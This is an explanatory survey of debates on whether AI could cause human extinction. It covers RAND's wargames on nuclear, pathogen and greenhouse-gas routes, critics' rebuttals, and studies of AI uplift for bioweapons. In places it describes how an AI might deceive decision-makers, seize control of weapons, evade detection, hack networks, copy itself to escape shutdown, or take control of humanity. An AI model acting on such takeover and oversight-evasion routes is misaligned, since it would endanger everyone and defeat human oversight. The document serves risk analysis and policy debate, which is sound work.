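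The RAND team considered three ways AI could help start a nuclear war: governments could include it in the chain of decision, it could deceive the people who decide, or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. All three affect how likely a war is, but none creates more warheads or makes cities burn longer. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, reports that the researchers "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

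### The last few thousand people

The researchers were less sure about pathogens. They could not determine whether an AI-assisted pandemic is a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out. Much of their difficulty comes from how few survivors humanity would need to recover. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so an attacker would have to kill nearly everyone on Earth and then continue killing survivors.

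| Share of 8.2 billion people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99994% | about 5,000 |

Past epidemics come nowhere near the bottom of this table. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates that the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and that diseases brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas. He knows of no credible work showing how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. An engineered disease could be worse than any natural one, but it would have to be worse by a very large factor to cause extinction.

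A disease can fail to kill people in two ways: it may not reach them, or it may reach them and not be fatal. If $N$ is the number of people alive, $r$ the share of them the disease reaches and $L$ the share of those who die, the number of survivors is:

$$S = N(1 - rL)$$

For only 5,000 people to survive, $r$ and $L$ would each have to be at least 99.99994%. A disease that killed everyone it infected but missed one person in a thousand would leave 8.2 million people alive, and making it deadlier would not lower that number.

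Vermeer and his colleagues think someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that AI could help it reach the whole world quickly. Their case for human survival therefore depends on communities that would cut themselves off once they learned what was happening, rather than on people recovering from the disease. To kill everyone, an attacker would have to find these communities and infect them or destroy them some other way. New Zealand alone has about five million people, a thousand times the number in the bottom row of the table.

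Isolated communities also matter because their members would survive together. If a disease reached everyone and killed 99.99% of them, the 820,000 survivors would be scattered at random. A city of ten million would have a thousand survivors, and a typical town of 10,000 would have one, who might never meet another living person. If the disease instead missed a few islands with 820,000 inhabitants, those people would still have their families, farms, tools and doctors. They would have a far better chance of raising another generation than the same number of scattered survivors.

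This defence depends on warning, because a community that learns of a pandemic after the first infected visitor has arrived cannot keep it out. Remote places also vary in how long they can do without imported food, fuel and medicine. The arithmetic shows what an attacker has to achieve, but not how many communities would close their borders in time.

### Heating the planet

The third scenario posed the strongest challenge to the RAND team's hypothesis. The team thought ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and remain in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that releasing a mass of these gases smaller than the world's annual plastic production would be enough to make the whole planet uninhabitable for humans.

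According to The Sociable, the report calls releasing these gases "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". Even isolated populations would not be safe, because the atmosphere carries the gases everywhere. The obstacle is secrecy, since someone would have to manufacture chemicals on a huge scale and hide the purpose, the work and its effects until it was too late to stop. The researchers say nobody could do this by accident.

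They also say it is "unclear how AI might be instrumental". A government could in principle build the factories without AI, which might help to manage or conceal them but would not be what made the threat possible. So this scenario is a stronger argument against the claim that nothing can kill everyone than for the claim that AI would do it.

The researchers dismissed one of the three threats, could not reach a conclusion on another, and accepted the third as a real route to extinction, though AI's role in it was uncertain. Vermeer's summary is that extinction would be very hard but not impossible. This is considerably weaker than a finding that AI could not cause human extinction.

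### What an attacker would need

The RAND team identified four things that an AI would need in order to exterminate humanity. It would have to:

1. have extinction as its objective;
2. control the physical systems that create the threat, such as the means to launch missiles or make chemicals;
3. persuade people to help, or deceive them, and avoid detection for long enough;
4. keep operating without people to maintain it.

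Vermeer says an AI that lacks any of the four would fail. He thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that has them all, perhaps unintentionally.

The fourth requirement is that the AI keep running after the attack kills the people who maintain its power stations and data centres. Otherwise, it would probably shut down while survivors remained. In the pathogen scenario, it would have to reach isolated groups just as its infrastructure was failing. Capable robots might solve the problem, but they would have to maintain the power supply and themselves as well as hunt for survivors.

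The requirements for extermination change if people are the attackers and AI is their tool. The attackers would supply the goal of killing everyone, although few groups have ever had it. They would need fewer robots because they could do physical work themselves, such as repairing generators. But they would still need secrecy, and they would have to stay alive and organised long enough to find the last survivors. For humanity to go extinct, they would then have to die too, whereas a group like RISE meant to survive and repopulate the Earth.

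In all three scenarios, the researchers found extinction implausible unless someone was deliberately seeking it. A war that escalates by accident, or a pathogen that leaks from a military laboratory, might kill billions, but nobody would be trying to kill the survivors. If this finding is right, the argument that reckless governments could accidentally end humanity is much weaker than the argument that they could devastate it.

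The researchers concede that an attacker might combine methods. A pathogen would not need to be more than 99% lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. This matters because the nuclear finding depends on people being numerous and widespread, and a pandemic would leave them fewer and less widespread before any missiles were launched.

Three catastrophes that each killed 99% of people, independently of one another, would leave 8,200 alive out of 8.2 billion. Many more would survive if the same remote places escaped all three, and fewer if an attacker targeted each new attack at the survivors of the last. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that pathogens combined with other factors may be the most plausible way for disease to contribute to extinction, but he still calls extinction "a very high bar" even for several threats together.

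### Control instead of a weapon

A month after RAND's report, the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam published a reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). The Observatory objects that RAND's researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. Its main objection is that anyone who wants to exterminate humanity should first take control of it.

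Conquerors seldom have to kill everyone who might resist. The Observatory cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands. The country then surrendered. An AI, or a team of people led by one, might similarly need to kill only a small part of humanity to make the rest give up, and propaganda or bribery might reduce the number further. Once in control, it could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan", without needing a weapon that kills 99.99994% of people.

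The Rotterdam example supports part of this. The occupiers later murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, with help from local records and officials, which shows how much easier mass killing becomes after a surrender. But the bombing followed a ground invasion by a much larger neighbour, so gaining control took more than the 1,150 deaths. The Dutch also surrendered because they expected most of the population to survive. People who know that the victor intends to kill them all have nothing to gain by surrendering, so anyone planning extermination would have to hide it. And the occupation ended after five years because foreign armies defeated Germany. A ruler of the whole world would have no outside enemies, but nobody has ever held that position.

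In the discussion below the post, one reader objected that this unfairly changes the question, because RAND deliberately limited its study to techniques that might kill everyone, and loss of control does not make a nuclear weapon more destructive. Another participant answered that someone with control could order part of the population to kill the rest, and would have billions of years to do it.

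Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. RAND examined whether a weapon could kill everyone while people were free to flee, hide and fight back. The Observatory is concerned with whether someone could take away that freedom for good. A rough formula includes both routes:

$$P(E) \approx P(\text{direct}) + P(\text{control}) \times P(E \mid \text{control})$$

Suppose a direct attack has a one in 100,000 chance of causing extinction this century. Suppose also that someone has a one in 100 chance of gaining lasting control of the world, and that such a ruler would have a one in 100 chance of exterminating everyone. The probability of extinction through control is then one in 10,000, ten times that of extinction by direct attack. These numbers are invented, but they show why a low risk from direct attack doesn't establish that the total risk is low. The risk from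 control has little to do with how lethal any weapon is, so anyone who relies on it has to argue about politics, surveillance and the security of armies.

That argument is harder to make for a human dictator than for an AI. A dictator usually needs subjects to farm, fight and govern, at least until machines can replace them. A dictator also has decades rather than billions of years, so the plan would have to pass through a series of successors who all wanted everyone dead, including themselves. A permanent dictatorship that keeps its subjects alive is easier to imagine.

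The Observatory also criticises RAND's advice as an irresponsible "wait and see" approach. Vermeer denies that the precautionary principle requires people to stop developing AI, because they value its benefits highly and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear weapons, restrict the heat-trapping gases, improve pandemic monitoring and invest in AI safety research. "Wait and see" seems an unfair label for the advice of someone who recommends nuclear disarmament, although none of his measures would stop anyone from building a more dangerous AI.

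### AI as a risk factor

AI might also contribute to extinction without being used as a weapon or taking control. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Ord's concept of an existential risk factor, which is a situation or event that may not threaten humanity's future by itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or reduces people's ability to respond to one. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might leave most people alive yet push governments to use nuclear weapons or develop new biological ones.

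Bucknall, who did this work as an intern at the Existential Risk Observatory, and Dori-Hacohen do not assume any superhuman AI. They trace several routes through effects that AI already has or could soon have:

- Competition over AI increases tension between states. This could lead to war, and it also diverts attention and money from other dangers.
- Recommendation systems on social media spread falsehoods and deepen political divisions. Parliaments then find it harder to pass laws, and the public may not cooperate in a pandemic, as when conspiracy theories about vaccines spread during COVID-19.
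- Surveillance systems make it easier for a repressive government to stay in power indefinitely.
- Malicious users might get help with designing pathogens or running disinformation campaigns.

They draw these routes as a diagram with arrows from AI, through its effects on society, to six sources of existential risk. Tension between states affects five of the six, so they tentatively give it priority for research. They consider surveillance less important, because it affects only the chance of a stable repressive regime. They acknowledge that counting arrows is a crude way to rank dangers, since one arrow could matter more than all the others. The diagram also leaves out ways AI might reduce existential risk, so it cannot show whether AI's overall effect is good or bad.

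The examples of weak institutions are more persuasive than the ranking. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Ord's observation that the Biological Weapons Convention had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. If AI increases the number of people who can misuse biology, an institution of that size has little capacity to respond.

A risk factor can add a lot to the chance of catastrophe while adding very little to the chance of extinction. Suppose AI doubles the chance of a major nuclear war in the next decade from 5% to 10%, and one such war in a thousand would cause extinction. The chance of extinction also doubles, but only from one in 20,000 to one in 10,000. The indirect route therefore fits the middle position fairly well, unless something makes extinction likely after a collapse.

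### After the first collapse

Extinction would require something that prevented recovery everywhere. If Australia starved but Argentina did not, or if one island kept out a pandemic, survivors could eventually spread to other regions. For the species to die out, each surviving group would have to become too small to reproduce, run out of food, or die in some later disaster before its numbers recovered.

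The RAND researchers write that a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived the first one. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a world so damaged by nuclear war that it could not organise a mission to divert an asteroid.

The risk that a natural disaster would kill the remaining survivors depends on how long recovery takes and how often such disasters occur. If 5,000 survivors increased by 1% a year, they would reach 8.2 billion after about 1,400 years. At 0.1% a year, it would take about 14,000 years. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the human genus has existed, that natural events have less than a one in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any year. Over 14,000 years, that adds up to less than 2%. The estimate is useful here because for most of the genus's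 history people had no cities, medicine or stored grain, much like the survivors of a collapse.

However, it probably understates the danger to a group of 5,000. Early humans lived across large areas, whereas a single drought or epidemic could kill a group confined to one valley or island. The risk would therefore be highest in the first few decades and fall as people multiplied and spread out. Survivors might also face problems that early humans never had, such as an altered climate, a pathogen that persists in animals, or leftover weapons.

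AI is unlikely to deliver this second blow unless it can keep running without the people who maintain its power supply and computers. Its largest contribution would be to make the first collapse more likely or more complete. After that, survival would depend on whether people could grow food without imported fuel and fertiliser, and whether they had stored seed and hand tools beforehand.

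## The case that the extinction scenario is overstated or a distraction

RAND's researchers took the extinction scenario seriously enough to test it, but other critics think it deserves little place in public debate. The argument intensified in September 2026 after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Ball recounts in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Coxon accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task.

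Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, says the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water" and calls them "sci-fi". He made the comments in *How AI could put humanity at risk*, an Associated Press story published by the Los Angeles Times. He also thinks the leading laboratories find these arguments tempting because they help to recruit "certain types of folks".

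He claims both that the arguments are wrong and that the companies benefit from them. Other critics add that physical and institutional obstacles would stop a disaster well short of extinction, or that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that is happening now. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. For example, the companies could benefit from a warning that is also correct. Most of the objections also concern AI that turns on its makers, and some are weaker when the danger is a person using AI as a weapon.

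### Whether the scenario is plausible

Coxon helped the sceptics' case by admitting that he found it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" in which AI ends humanity. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* offers an explanation that it credits to Marcus, a well-known critic of AI: most people in the industry who predict extinction know very little about the fields in which they expect it to begin. Someone who builds chatbots may not know how a virus spreads or how an officer checks a missile warning.

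That is a good reason to discount an engineer's confident story about a plague, but not to discount the same story from a virologist. Marcus is also less dismissive than Guerrero-Saade. He thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon, but finds his account of how people think inside two leading laboratories disconcerting and plausible. (He is calling the account of the laboratories plausible, not human extinction.)

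Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more careful case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show that it is. The asteroid YR4 posed this kind of risk. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but its course already determined whether it would hit, and further measurements settled the question. A forecast that nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening in the next decade is different, because it depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

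They don't call misuse speculative, and they write that the risk of bioweapons "is real". But whether any pathogen could kill everyone is uncertain in the same way the asteroid's path was, so by their definition extinction by bioweapon is partly speculative, even though bioterrorism isn't. Speculative risks can still deserve attention, as YR4 did until astronomers had measured its path more precisely.

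Other critics accept that extinction is possible but deny that this makes it a priority. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) compares the case for prioritising the risk from superintelligence to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell is infinitely bad, however unlikely it may be. Proponents can make their case with a finite loss of eight billion deaths instead, and the dispute is then about how likely extinction is.

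The critics disagree about the probability of extinction by AI. Richards and colleagues' argument depends on it being low, and they compare it to that of a large asteroid strike, which societies spend little to prevent because it is so unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone has grounds for giving a number. They argue that AI risk can't be estimated from records of similar cases, as car insurers do with accidents, or calculated exactly, as poker players do with their odds. If they are right, nobody can show that the probability is high or that it is low.

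### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

Richards and colleagues also argue that people would have many chances to intervene. They note that one species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or altering its environment. AI does none of these things to people and depends on them for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would presumably have reason to keep them alive. Only a fully automated economy, from mines to chip factories, would remove that dependence. Robotics advances more slowly than software, and people could halt the automation at each stage. Governments would also have to build autonomous weapons of mass destruction before an AI could fire them.

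Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that most of the checkpoints come too late, because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, hack into military networks, manipulate people, and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. This reply depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence, which includes being better than people at planning and persuasion. The checkpoints are much stronger against a less capable system.

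The remaining checkpoint is the decision not to build a superintelligence. It works only if people recognise a dangerous system in advance and every developer holds back. Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for in 2023. The Los Angeles Times story reports that several AI executives had endorsed slowing down by September 2026, which is more encouraging, although a slowdown is harder to carry out than to endorse.

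These obstacles look very different when the attacker is human:

| Obstacle | An AI acting alone | People using AI as a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Need for people to supply power and repairs | Strong until robots can do the work | Weak, because attackers can do it themselves |
| Access to weapons of mass destruction | Someone must grant it, or the AI must hack or trick its way in | Some governments already have it; terrorists must build or steal a weapon |
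| Self-preservation | A reason to keep people alive | Deters most attackers, but not those willing to die |
| The off switch | Works unless the AI has prepared for it | Does nothing about a virus already released |
| Need for materials and equipment | Sellers can check orders | Sellers can check orders |

The biological argument is no reason to worry less about human attackers either, since people have driven many other species extinct. Richards and colleagues add that intelligence doesn't decide which species die out, since the spread of plants in the Late Devonian probably helped to kill off many species that were more intelligent than plants. This undermines the idea that a superintelligence would exterminate people merely because it was smarter. It also means that a weapon, such as a virus, wouldn't need to be intelligent to cause extinction.

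In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed the idea of extinction by AI, asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues note that he was worried about malicious users rather than superintelligence. Richards and his co-authors also accept that massive death from misuse is "a real possibility", so their essay offers little support for dismissing weaponised AI.

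Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument, which they call the argument from human frailty. On this view, AI endangers humanity only through human recklessness, error or malice, so people should work on those failings and devote few resources to AI takeover scenarios. They doubt that every AI disaster would require such a failing. Misuse, however, involves human malice by definition, so here the argument is a reason to concentrate on misuse but not to stop worrying about extinction.

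### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor take misuse seriously but think the main defences should be outside the AI model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and users find ways to trick the models. Their earlier article, *AI safety is not a model property*, treats such tricks as potentially fixable. The deeper problem is that a model often can't tell what a request is for. Someone who wants to break into a company's computers might ask for a summary of an employee's public profile and then for a friendly email to that person. A marketing department might ask for the same things. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training are better placed than the model to stop the attack.

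For biological weapons, the equivalent defences are screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. They work whether the attacker learned the method from a chatbot or a textbook. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. This is convincing if AI helps attackers only a little, but if it helps them a lot, AI is part of the cause, and the same controls have to stop a much larger number of competent attackers.

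The alternative is nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they add that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium in nuclear nonproliferation. They think models that anyone can use are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay wide access only by that long. The delay would help only if defenders used it.

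Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how the two kinds of defence combine. Suppose 100 people a year try to make a pathogen with AI's help, models refuse to help half of them, and DNA screening stops 90% of the rest. Five get through, compared with ten if there were no refusals and fifty if there were no screening. Screening stops a larger share of attempts, but refusals still halve the number of attacks. Refusals would have no effect if every attacker switched to a downloaded model without safeguards.

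The example is compatible with the argument in *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025) that targeted restrictions on certain capabilities will be justified. These might control who can use certain models, or filter what the models produce. Narayanan and Kapoor regard voluntary testing before release as fairly mild, and think it could give defenders time to prepare. They object much more strongly to bans on open-weight models and to government licences for AI development, because these burden people who have done nothing wrong and could lead to permanent control over research.

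In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that businesses may take years to reorganise around AI, while an attacker can use it immediately. They also concede that AI might upset the balance between attack and defence, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They call governments' record on resilience "underwhelming". *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that gradual effects don't make a technology normal. This is a reasonable complaint about their economic forecast, but their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more, not on how gradually AI spreads.

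A bigger weakness is that much of their evidence comes from software. A programmer can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of computers, but nobody can update eight billion immune systems that way. Resilience also includes recovering from attacks and learning from them, which is impossible if nobody survives. Resilience could prevent extinction only by working in advance, to keep a disaster from reaching everyone.

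### Whether the warnings are a sales pitch

Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. He writes that its leaders present AI as the product of their own genius and imply that this is why it is so dangerous. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, likewise thinks extinction warnings can advertise how powerful the technology is. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024, *Journal of Medical Ethics*) describes the problem as a conflict of interest, because companies make money from AI and money can distort the judgement of people who are supposed to give ethical guidance.

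A conflict of interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence, and some of the people warning of extinction are independent. Brauner and Chan (2023), who volunteered to help write the 2023 extinction statement and collect signatures for it, say in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that most of the signatories, themselves included, were academics who did not work for industry. Swoboda and colleagues add that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products. Business Today, summarising an analysis in MIT Technology Review, similarly says that telling the public your product could be catastrophic is not an obvious way to sell it.

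The comparison with tobacco is less decisive than it looks. The risk of cancer did not help sell cigarettes, whereas an investor or a general may want AI because it is powerful enough to be dangerous. But warnings can also lead to regulation, which most companies would rather avoid.

Affiliations don't separate the two sides neatly either, and rejecting arguments because of the author's employer would mean rejecting several on both sides. Nick Clegg dismissed predictions of catastrophe while a senior executive at Meta. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the argument that existential risk is an illusion, is a vice president at Google, and Guerrero-Saade advises OpenAI. On the other side, Risto Uuk, who helped to test the sceptics' arguments, works for the Future of Life Institute.

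Companies that sell access to closed models have a further interest in warnings about weapons, because they would face fewer competitors if governments banned open-weight models to keep them from terrorists. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that nonproliferation would concentrate the market in this way.

Companies are also among the few organisations that can see how people misuse their models. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with a research proposal to make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. The Los Angeles Times reports that such research could also lead to better vaccines. By announcing the block, Anthropic both warned the public about a danger and advertised its own safeguards. Outside investigators could establish what the request involved if they had access to the company's records, but nobody can establish it by guessing at motives.

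### Whether the warnings crowd out present harms

Even a sincere and accurate warning could do harm by drawing effort away from more urgent problems. Richards and colleagues observe that governments pass a limited number of laws, researchers have limited time, and funders have to choose what to support. They think prioritising extinction may impair work on known harms such as mass surveillance and biased decisions, while work on those harms does not impair efforts to prevent extinction. Jecker and colleagues agree that dramatic warnings divert attention from present harms. As one example, they describe a preliminary study in which GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. They still want people to take existential risk seriously, alongside other problems.

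For the distraction claim to be true, present harms must receive less attention or money than they would have received without the extinction warnings:

$$\text{Displacement} = H_{\text{without}} - H_{\text{with}}$$

Extinction warnings divert attention or money from present harms if those harms would have received more without the warnings. Researchers can observe only what the harms received with them. Suppose annual funding for work on biased algorithms rises from $10 million to $12 million while extinction dominates the headlines. If it would otherwise have reached $15 million, the warnings displaced $3 million, even though funding grew. If it would have reached only $11 million, the warnings brought in an extra $1 million. Money given to extinction research might also have otherwise gone to malaria nets rather than to work on biased algorithms.

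Jecker and colleagues assert that attention has shifted but don't measure the shift. Swoboda and colleagues look for evidence of it, relying mostly on a 2023 blog post by Erich Grunewald. Grunewald examined Google search trends and the funding of AI ethics organisations, and found that interest in present harms had held steady or grown while concern about extinction was rising. Swoboda and colleagues add that California's governor signed laws on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They conclude that the distraction claim lacks empirical support.

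Their evidence counts against a collapse in attention to present harms, but it can't rule out slower growth. ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022 increased interest in almost everything about AI. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT, rather than talk of extinction, caused the surge in investment in generative AI, which grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. The same boom could have hidden losses for work on present harms. A better test would compare similar funders or parliamentary committees before and after some of them, but not others, took up extinction. Committees would be especially informative because they have a fixed number of hearings, so a new topic has to replace an old one.

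Some evidence also suggests that scientists did not lose sight of present problems. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists about AI in research, in which 58% said its results could entrench bias or discrimination. But the poll measured concern, and the distraction claim is also about how people spend their time and money.

Brauner and Chan reply instead that present harms and future disasters share some causes. One is that developers don't know how to make AI reliably do what they intend. An American health system used an algorithm to identify the patients who most needed care, but it measured need by past spending. The system had historically spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them. Another cause is pressure to introduce AI without enough checks. The Dutch tax authority used AI risk profiles in the name of efficiency, wrongly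 accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and pushed them into poverty. Brauner and Chan fear that the same weaknesses in much more powerful systems could lead to extinction.

This reply works better for misalignment than for misuse, because making AI more obedient would not stop a terrorist from using it. The pressure to release products quickly is relevant to both problems, and some of Brauner and Chan's remedies would help with weapons too. They propose having independent auditors check AI companies, having governments monitor large-scale computing, keeping humans in control of critical decisions, and avoiding lethal autonomous weapons altogether.

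Critics also disagree about whether weaponised AI is the distraction or the neglected problem. Richards and colleagues include military misuse among the pressing dangers that they say talk of rogue superintelligence obscures. Ashby, in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, classes nuclear command and bioweapons as existential risks, and wants governments to deal with both existential and near-term risks. Richards and colleagues support keeping AI out of nuclear command, a policy that would address a present danger under their classification and an existential one under Ashby's.

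For weapons, there is more common ground in the remedies than in the causes. DNA screening and better-defended hospitals would be worth having even if the worst possible attack killed only a hundred people. Competition for money is stronger over measures that matter only if nearly everyone might die, such as stocking a remote refuge for the last few thousand survivors.

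## Does AI make biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain?

The argument that weaponised AI could end humanity begins with the claim that AI reduces the skill a mass killer needs. In written tests, beginners with a chatbot answer technical questions far more accurately than beginners with only the internet. But in the one large laboratory trial so far, which used models from mid-2025, AI made little or no difference to whether beginners finished the work. For trained scientists, the evidence suggests that the newest models help considerably, though it comes mostly from AI developers.

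### From intention to mass casualties

Killing many people with a biological or chemical weapon takes roughly five stages. An attacker must first know what to make and how to make it, then obtain the materials and equipment, some of which governments regulate. They also need enough laboratory skill to carry out delicate procedures. Finally, they must produce enough of the agent in a usable form and deliver it to people before anyone stops them.

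The chance of getting through all five is a product:

$$P(\text{attack}) = P_{\text{knowledge}} \times P_{\text{materials}} \times P_{\text{skill}} \times P_{\text{production}} \times P_{\text{delivery}}$$

Each term is the chance that an attacker who has passed the earlier stages will pass that one. If every term is 50%, about 3% of attempts succeed, and a chatbot that gave every attacker the necessary knowledge would raise this to 6%. But if only 5% of attackers could acquire that knowledge on their own, the same chatbot would make success twenty times as likely. Good advice therefore matters much more if most attackers fail for lack of knowledge than if they fail for some other reason.

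Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* that general-purpose AI can explain procedures, troubleshoot laboratory errors and put scattered information in context faster than an internet search. They also report that some experts think novices would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures.

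Evidence about production and delivery is especially limited. Researchers who study these stages too closely may break national security laws or the treaties that ban such weapons, so they usually test harmless substitutes or ask experts to judge written plans. Some relevant data is classified, and developers withhold some of their results. Researchers have also tested AI less on chemical weapons than on biological ones.

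### Plans and answers on paper

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes one of the first controlled tests, a RAND red-team exercise in which 15 small teams played the attackers. RAND randomly assigned each team to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up in about 64% of such exercises if AI made no difference). RAND concluded that the models of the time had not measurably changed the risk of an attack.

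Those models dated from the summer of 2023, and an exercise with 15 teams could have detected only a large effect. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating this study, or another similar early experiment, as conclusive.

Newer models are much better at answering biology questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts with only the internet, and the novices with language models beat the experts on three. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

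A complete plan requires more than correct answers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) reports a study of 527 non-experts, most of whom had taken at least one relevant college course. Some planned an attack with an unnamed pre-release model, some with only a search engine, and some with a search engine on the first day and the model on the second. The biological, chemical and radiological scenarios involved a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted at least 100 casualties. The nuclear scenario involved smuggling material on a larger budget. Experts graded the plans without knowing which AI had helped write.

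| Type of weapon | AI-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivery with AI | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

The model often gave expert-level instruction without improving the plans much more than an internet search would have. Only radiological plans improved enough to count as "material uplift", and a radiological weapon cannot spread from person to person. The researchers, several of whom work or worked for Amazon, report that the model no longer crossed their thresholds after further training and filtering.

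Under their strict definition, a material uplift had to be statistically significant, cover at least a tenth of the measure's range, and appear both when people planned from scratch and when they revised an existing plan. On a scale from 0 to 100%, a rise in the chance of delivery from 1% to 7% would not count, though it would make delivery seven times as likely. A finding of "no material uplift" therefore does not rule out that AI helped. The chances are also only experts' estimates, since nobody carried out the plans.

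### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience took part at a lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the developers' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

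Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless substitutes. Nobody taught them the procedures or told them which supplies to choose, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). This difference doesn't show that AI made people worse at the tasks, because one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

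AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the group with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps into which the researchers divided the tasks. But participants struggled when they needed the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend supplies, because the models often got these wrong.

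Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. They estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

If 10 in 100 novices could complete a task unaided, the estimate implies that 14 would succeed with AI, with an interval from 7 to 26. The trial is therefore compatible with AI slightly hindering novices, making no difference, or more than doubling their success rate. Hong and colleagues put the probability that AI helps at 85.5%, which is suggestive but far from conclusive. The trial is much stronger evidence against a very large effect. Mid-2025 models almost certainly did not make novices ten times as likely to succeed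 at a typical task.

The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at the success rates it produced. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the rates observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI doubled the odds of success.

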